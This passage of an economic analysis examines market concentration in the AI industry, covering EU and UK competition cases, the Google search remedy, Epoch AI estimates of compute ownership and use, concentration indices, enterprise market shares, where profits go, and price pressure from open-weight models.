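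The Commission's preliminary view imposes no duties on the companies. The Commission opened the investigations on November 18, 2025, and expected findings within 12 months (legalpdf, 2025, *European Commission Investigates Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Under DMA*). If it confirms its view, the companies will have six months to comply. They would have to make it easier for customers to leave and take their data with them, and could not use business customers' private data to compete with those customers. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide sales, or more for repeat offenders. Amazon's sales were $575 billion in 2023, so even on that older figure, a 10% fine would exceed $57 billion.

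The rule on private data comes closest to addressing the FTC's third concern. If Anthropic counts as a business customer of AWS, the rule would bar Amazon from using data from Anthropic's cloud use to improve its Nova models, but it might not cover what Amazon learns as an investor. Designation wouldn't cancel Anthropic's spending commitments, and Google Cloud isn't part of the case. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned takeovers in the digital sector, but they don't have to report minority stakes that don't give them control.

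### The Google search ruling and Gemini

The American court case that bears most directly on AI distribution is the search case against Google. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ruled on the remedy. He forbade exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant and Gemini app, but refused to make Google sell Chrome.

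Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't make the payment conditional on leaving out ChatGPT. Mehta later limited deals for default placement to one year. Gemini had no monopoly, but without the ban on exclusive deals, Google could have used the kind of contract it had used in search to protect its position in AI assistants. Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He gave new competition from AI companies as one reason for restraint, so ChatGPT's success helped Google avoid a forced sale of Chrome.

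The ruling leaves Google's own products largely alone. Before the ruling, the AI Now Institute argued that adding Gemini to search gave Google an "unbeatable" way to reach captive users. The ruling still allows this, and its rule about distributing an app probably doesn't cover most of Apple's deal to build its own models on Gemini. Britain went a little further on search in October 2025, when it gave Google "strategic market status" (CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*), which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. The status covers the AI answers in Google's search results but, for now, not the separate Gemini assistant.

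AI Now was right about the channel but too confident about the result, since ChatGPT was still well ahead in May 2026.

### The worries of 2025 after two years

Almost two years after the FTC's report, its worries have fared very differently:

| Worry in January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclusive terms tie a lab to one cloud | OpenAI and Anthropic both sell through the three largest clouds |
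| Spending commitments make it costly to leave | Anthropic's minimum with Amazon went from $4bn to $110bn, and with Google from $3bn to $121bn |
| Cloud firms starve labs that aren't their partners | each large cloud firm supplies both leading labs, but start-ups may still struggle |
| Cloud firms exploit the labs' information | Anthropic still warns of this, with no public proof that it has happened |

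Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI ended without an order from any competition authority. OpenAI's need for computing power and Amazon's offer are enough to explain the change, though official scrutiny may have helped a little. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while several authorities were looking at the partnership.

The growth in spending commitments is hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon required $4 billion over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. The current one averages $11 billion a year, about 14 times as much. Anthropic's revenue has probably grown faster than that since 2023, so the new commitment may take a smaller share of its revenue. A minimum payment also doesn't stop a lab from adding a second supplier, as exclusivity would.

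The FTC's staff feared that a cloud firm would withhold computing from smaller labs to protect its partner. The shortage now comes partly from the large labs themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve gigawatts of computing capacity years ahead, which can leave a start-up short even if no cloud firm means to harm it, and a ban on exclusive partnerships wouldn't help that start-up.

### Is the market rigged?

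AI Now argued in 2025 that "the house always wins" in AI, accusing the big cloud firms of gaming the market so that they would benefit whichever AI products succeeded. In its view, these firms control the supply if computing stays scarce, and if models become more efficient, their costs fall and people use AI more. Their profits from other businesses let them survive bad investments, and even CoreWeave, a would-be competitor, depended heavily on Microsoft as a customer.

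The argument leaves out a third possibility, that cloud firms build more than customers will pay for. Cheaper AI helps them only if use grows enough. When the price of computing a task falls by 80%, customers must buy five times as many tasks to keep spending level. So far demand has grown fast enough to keep the data centres busy, but that may not continue. AI Now also thought OpenAI was unlikely to make much money from ChatGPT's huge audience, but by mid-2026 OpenAI's sales were running at more than $40 billion a year.

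The cloud firms have had to compete for the labs, and the labs for customers, which is evidence against the claim that the market is rigged. Amazon paid heavily for a place in OpenAI's business that Microsoft had reserved for itself. Microsoft threatened to sue over the deal, which would have been unlikely if the big firms were fixing the outcome together. Google sells its closest rivals' models, and the price of a model of a given quality has fallen steeply.

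Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications for the EU* that several models can be available while all of them depend on the same few clouds and chip makers. A hospital that switches from Claude to GPT may still be paying Amazon, and an outage at Amazon could stop both models. Marciniak considers competition law necessary but not sufficient, and wants public computing for researchers and a way for people to challenge decisions by providers they can't easily replace.

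Both descriptions fit the evidence better than "rigged" does. The large firms compete hard with one another, but together they collect a large part of what the labs spend. Competition law is much better at dealing with a company that shuts out its rivals than with a small group of companies that everyone has to pay.

Competition among the labs also depends on investors' willingness to fund their losses. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*). American railways consolidated this way after the panic of 1893. About a quarter of the network went into bankruptcy, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of the failed lines into a few large systems.

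The comparison is plausible for OpenAI, which loses a lot of money, and for smaller labs. Alphabet could pay for a takeover from its ordinary profits when few others could borrow. But a bust would also hurt the buyers, whose stakes in the labs would lose value and whose data centres might be half empty. Anthropic has a large cash reserve and founders who can outvote any hostile bidder.

A takeover would give the authorities the power of review that the partnerships avoided. But American law has a "failing firm" defence, which lets a buyer argue that the target would otherwise close, couldn't recover through bankruptcy, and had looked without success for a less harmful buyer. In a severe bust, Google, Microsoft and Amazon might be the only companies able to run a failed lab's models at full scale.

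A large firm may not even need to buy the company. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired the leaders of a struggling AI start-up and licensed its technology without buying the start-up. The CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it. Wheeler's advice to act early therefore makes sense, but regulators would have to limit what large firms may buy or hire before anyone knows which labs will fail.

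## How computing, sales and profits are divided across the industry

How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on the measure used. Five large companies own most of the world's AI chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI collect most of the money that customers pay directly for models. But the industry looks highly competitive when measured by the number of models released.

### Who owns the computing and who uses it

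Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together hold about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. In a more detailed calculation, it found that the five companies owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have sold or deployed, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates also omit chips smuggled into China, include some chips that are not yet installed, and credit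 some data centres to one company although outside investors own part of them.

The labs own very little of the computing power they use, so Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership. The first two columns of figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides the central estimates by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for the number of H100-equivalents running at the time.

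| Lab | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX's xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the total, within the 15–20% that Epoch AI had estimated in May. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. The total of 16million in operation is also uncertain, because it assumes that chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million were running, and every share in the table should be a third higher.

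The OpenAI estimate is more reliable than the Anthropic one. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumed that, as OpenAI added capacity, it installed chips in the same mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. That gives roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got a similar figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's capacity.

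Shares of ownership and shares of use shouldn't be added together, because the same chip can count as Microsoft's in one and OpenAI's in the other. How much power each side has over that chip depends on the contract. A cloud provider that has rented out a chip for five years can't take it back to train its own model, but it can ask for more money when the contract ends. SpaceX can ask for more money much sooner because its notice period is 90 days.

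### Could two labs end up using most of it?

In the same May article, Epoch AI worked through a simple projection. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple what they use every year, while the world total only triples. Their share then grows by a third each year (4 divided by 3):

| Years from the start | The two labs' share | Growth left for everyone else in the next year |
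|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 27% | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 36% | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 47% | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 63% | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 84% | impossible |

The labs' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. The last column, which isn't part of Epoch AI's projection, shows what this would mean for everyone else's computing. If the world starts with 100 units of computing, it has 300 a year later. The labs go from 20 units to 80, so everyone else goes from 80 to 220, or 2.75 times as much. In the fifth year everyone else's computing can grow by only about 30%, and in the sixth the labs would need more computing than the world would have.

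These trends therefore cannot all continue, and at least one will probably change well before the fifth year. Google and Meta own their chips and want them for their own models, so they are unlikely to stop expanding to make room for the labs. The world could instead build computing faster, but Epoch AI calculates that once the labs have absorbed the spare computing, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if total spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and two more doublings would take it to about $4 trillion.

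So far, the two labs have been gaining share about as fast as in the projection. World capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with an average of 3.3 times a year since 2022 in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at three times a year. If each lab's capacity grew as fast as its spending, their combined capacity grew about 3.4 times, a third faster than the world total, and would reach about 24% of that total by the end of 2026. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, because newer chips do more work per dollar and Anthropic has paid high prices for short-term rentals.

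The labs also have strong reasons to outbid other users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing threefold to fourfold a year, while demand for them is growing about tenfold. In August, Hutcheson argued in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), based on Anthropic's contracts, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to getting more compute. This still looks right for Anthropic, which raised nearly $120 billion in November, but it is less convincing for OpenAI since the autumn sell-off.

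Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes a bolder forecast, reported in Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI computing power will belong to just two companies"). He expects the two labs to be taking half of all new computing by the end of 2027. He reasons that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity would soon provide more computing power than everything built before.

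However, if the two labs took half of the new computing every year, their share of the total would approach 50% but never pass it. For Patel's conclusion to hold, they would have to take well over half in 2028. "Belong" is also misleading, since they would rent most of the computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### Counting models and counting money

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of firms' market shares. If three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 2.6. If the two smaller firms merged, two firms would each have 50% of the market and the index would rise to 5,000.

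Akimitsu reports a concentration index of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, which is what a market of about 20 equal-sized firms would have. The index is based on the number of models each organisation released, so a model with hundreds of millions of users counts the same as one with hardly any. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample (48%), and American ones released 68. But China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

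The index looks very different if it is based on sales. The rough calculation below takes the two labs' annual sales rates for the summer of 2026 from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). For Google, it uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of Gemini's direct sales, and the Chinese figure is 10% of the two labs' total.

| Seller | Annual rate of sales | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
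| Anthropic | $65bn | 51% | 2,620 |
| OpenAI | $40bn | 31% | 990 |
| Google (Gemini) | $12bn | 9% | 90 |
| Six Chinese firms | $10bn in total | 8% in total | 10, if equal in size |

These add up to about 3,700, which is twice the 1,800 threshold above which American authorities call a market highly concentrated, and more than seven times the index based on models. The calculation leaves out Meta, xAI, Mistral and others, and it counts no Google revenue for the Gemini answers in its search results, which nobody pays for directly. Even so, the missing revenue would have to be very large to bring the index below 1,800.

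*Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, an article on the news site The Information, also supports this. Its headline doesn't give the split between the two companies, but the squares of their shares would add up to at least 3,960, the total if each had 44.5%. That figure excludes Google and the rest of big tech, so it overstates concentration in the whole market.

Ownership of computing is less concentrated than sales of models. Akimitsu's concentration index for cloud services of every kind is 1,410, about the same as for a market split equally among seven firms. Google owns about a quarter of the world's computing power from AI chips, Meta owns about 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own roughly 36%. The index for AI chips alone is about 1,200 under any reasonable split among those three.

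A low index does little to help a lab find computing during a shortage, because five owners won't compete for its business if none of them has spare chips. The index also doesn't measure the power of governments. When Akimitsu groups the developers by country instead, the index rises from about 3,000 in 2023 to 5,500 in 2026, because the United States and China produce almost all frontier models. Their governments therefore have authority over nearly every leading developer.

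### Who sells to businesses

The best-known surveys of business customers come from investors in the labs. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in mid-2025, with 32% of businesses' use of language models. OpenAI had 25%, down from 50% at the end of 2023, followed by Google with 20%, Meta with 9% and DeepSeek with 1%. These shares measure use in working products, not spending.

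a16z, another venture firm, which reportedly owns shares in OpenAI, got a very different result. It found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Some 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in working products and 44% used Anthropic's. The sample was 100 chief information officers from Forbes' list of the world's 2,000 largest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

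Both firms could have honestly got results that suit their investments. Very large companies often signed up with OpenAI early, through Microsoft. Many of Anthropic's heaviest users were young software firms, which a survey of the 2,000 largest companies would miss.

Sales figures are better evidence now that Anthropic publishes them. If businesses that pay by usage still provided about 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, they paid Anthropic about $13.6 billion, more than the $10 billion OpenAI took from all its customers, including ChatGPT subscribers. The officers in a16z's survey had expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic 18%, but the forecast for Anthropic now looks much too low.

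Accounting differences somewhat exaggerate Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud providers. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 of every $100 that customers spent on its models through Microsoft, and it now receives nothing from such sales. Its revenue therefore excludes a good deal of what businesses spend on its models.

Annual rates based on a single month are even less reliable. Patience reports that OpenAI's rate was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion in earlier press reports.

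The labs also share the business market with companies that build on their models. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that more than half of business spending on AI went to applications, and counted at least 50 AI products with annual sales above $100 million. Some of that money still goes to the labs, because application makers pay them for the models.

### Where the profits go

The most profitable companies are the ones that sell to the labs:

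| Business | Quarter | Operating profit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | to October 2025 | $36.0bn | reported, on sales of $57.0bn |
| Amazon Web Services | to September 2026 | about $17.7bn | 55% above $11.4bn a year earlier |
| Google Cloud | to September 2026 | about $11bn | 36% of $30.7bn in sales |
| Microsoft Azure | – | not published separately | – |
| Anthropic | to September 2026 | –$0.6bn | reported |
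| OpenAI | to September 2026 | about –$13.6bn | Pejic's comparison with Anthropic |

Nvidia's figure is a year older than the others, and the current one is almost certainly higher because its largest customers have sharply increased their spending. The cloud figures include ordinary storage and business software. SpaceX is now a profitable supplier too. Parekh reports that the AI business produced SpaceX's first profit as a public company, and Anthropic is its largest known AI customer.

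For every $100 that customers paid Anthropic in the third quarter, it spent $58 on computing and had an operating loss of about $3, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If its suppliers made the same margin as Google Cloud, they earned about $21 of profit from that $58. Without a one-off charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $8, still much less than its suppliers.

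This is the best evidence that big tech and the chip makers still have the stronger position, but it has three weaknesses. Anthropic chooses to spend heavily on research, and would look very profitable if it stopped, at least until a competitor released its next model. A company that sells a good product and invests all the proceeds isn't necessarily weak.

The suppliers' profits also depend on how long their chips last. A cloud provider that buys $50 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years records a cost of $8.3 billion a year. If the chips are worth using for only four years, the true cost is $12.5 billion a year, and the provider has overstated its annual profit by $4.2 billion.

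The cloud providers have to reinvest much of their profit to keep supplying the labs. Epoch AI found in May that the companies leading the construction were spending most of their operating profits on investment. The providers get this money back only if the labs go on paying. Nvidia is in a better position because it is paid when it sells the chips.

Operating profit is a better measure here than net profit because most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter was an accounting charge on convertible notes, although *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the loss largely to computing.

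### What limits the labs' prices

Even if two labs make most of the sales, open-weight models limit what they can charge. The limit is tighter when these models are closer behind the best closed ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap may be different in other fields, but if it is similar, a lab can charge a high price for a new ability for about half a year before a free model offers much the same.

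Some customers have already switched. By Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers' models for 33%. The Chinese figure greatly overstates those models' place in the wider market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenRouter's figures were skewed towards models that programmers can't easily get elsewhere.

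A model's share of usage can also differ from its share of spending. If the Chinese models on OpenRouter cost a tenth as much per token as the American ones, they would receive only about a sixth of the money, even with two-thirds of the tokens. That would fit both their popularity on OpenRouter and the small revenue of the Chinese firms.

Longpre and colleagues count downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face. Among models less than a year old, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American ones 15.8%, with most of the rest going to individuals and international groups. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60%. Big tech therefore no longer dominates downloads of open models, though download counts don't measure whether anyone used the models.

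PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) reported in June that efforts to control costs could slow the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's growth did slow in the following quarter, from about 144% to 47%. Growth of 47% in three months is still extremely fast, and a shortage of computing may explain the slowdown just as well as cheap competitors do.

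In the autumn, large customers began to bargain harder. Many commit to spending millions of dollars a year with a lab in return for a discount. Parekh, citing managers at three software firms, reports that Anthropic ends the discount when a customer reaches the limit in its contract. The customer must then negotiate a new agreement or pay more. A customer losing a 20% discount would pay a dollar for tokens that had cost 80 cents, an increase of 25%.

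The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes OpenAI as more flexible about discounts. By September, Amazon, Microsoft and software companies such as Workday were also discounting AI products as customers became choosier (The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*). In November, The Information's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* reported that big businesses were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers at renewal, when sellers normally try to get customers to commit to more.

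A few customers have much more bargaining power than the rest. Patience reports that two of them provided around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $3.3 billion. If both spent the same amount and one moved half of its work to another lab, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue.

Anthropic could be strict about pricing in the autumn because it was short of computing. A lab gains little from a discount that attracts more work if it must rent expensive chips at short notice to do that work. This will change as the data centres Anthropic has ordered open. Its largest contracts are take-or-pay, meaning it must pay for the computing whether or not it uses it, so it will have good reason to accept a lower price rather than leave chips idle.
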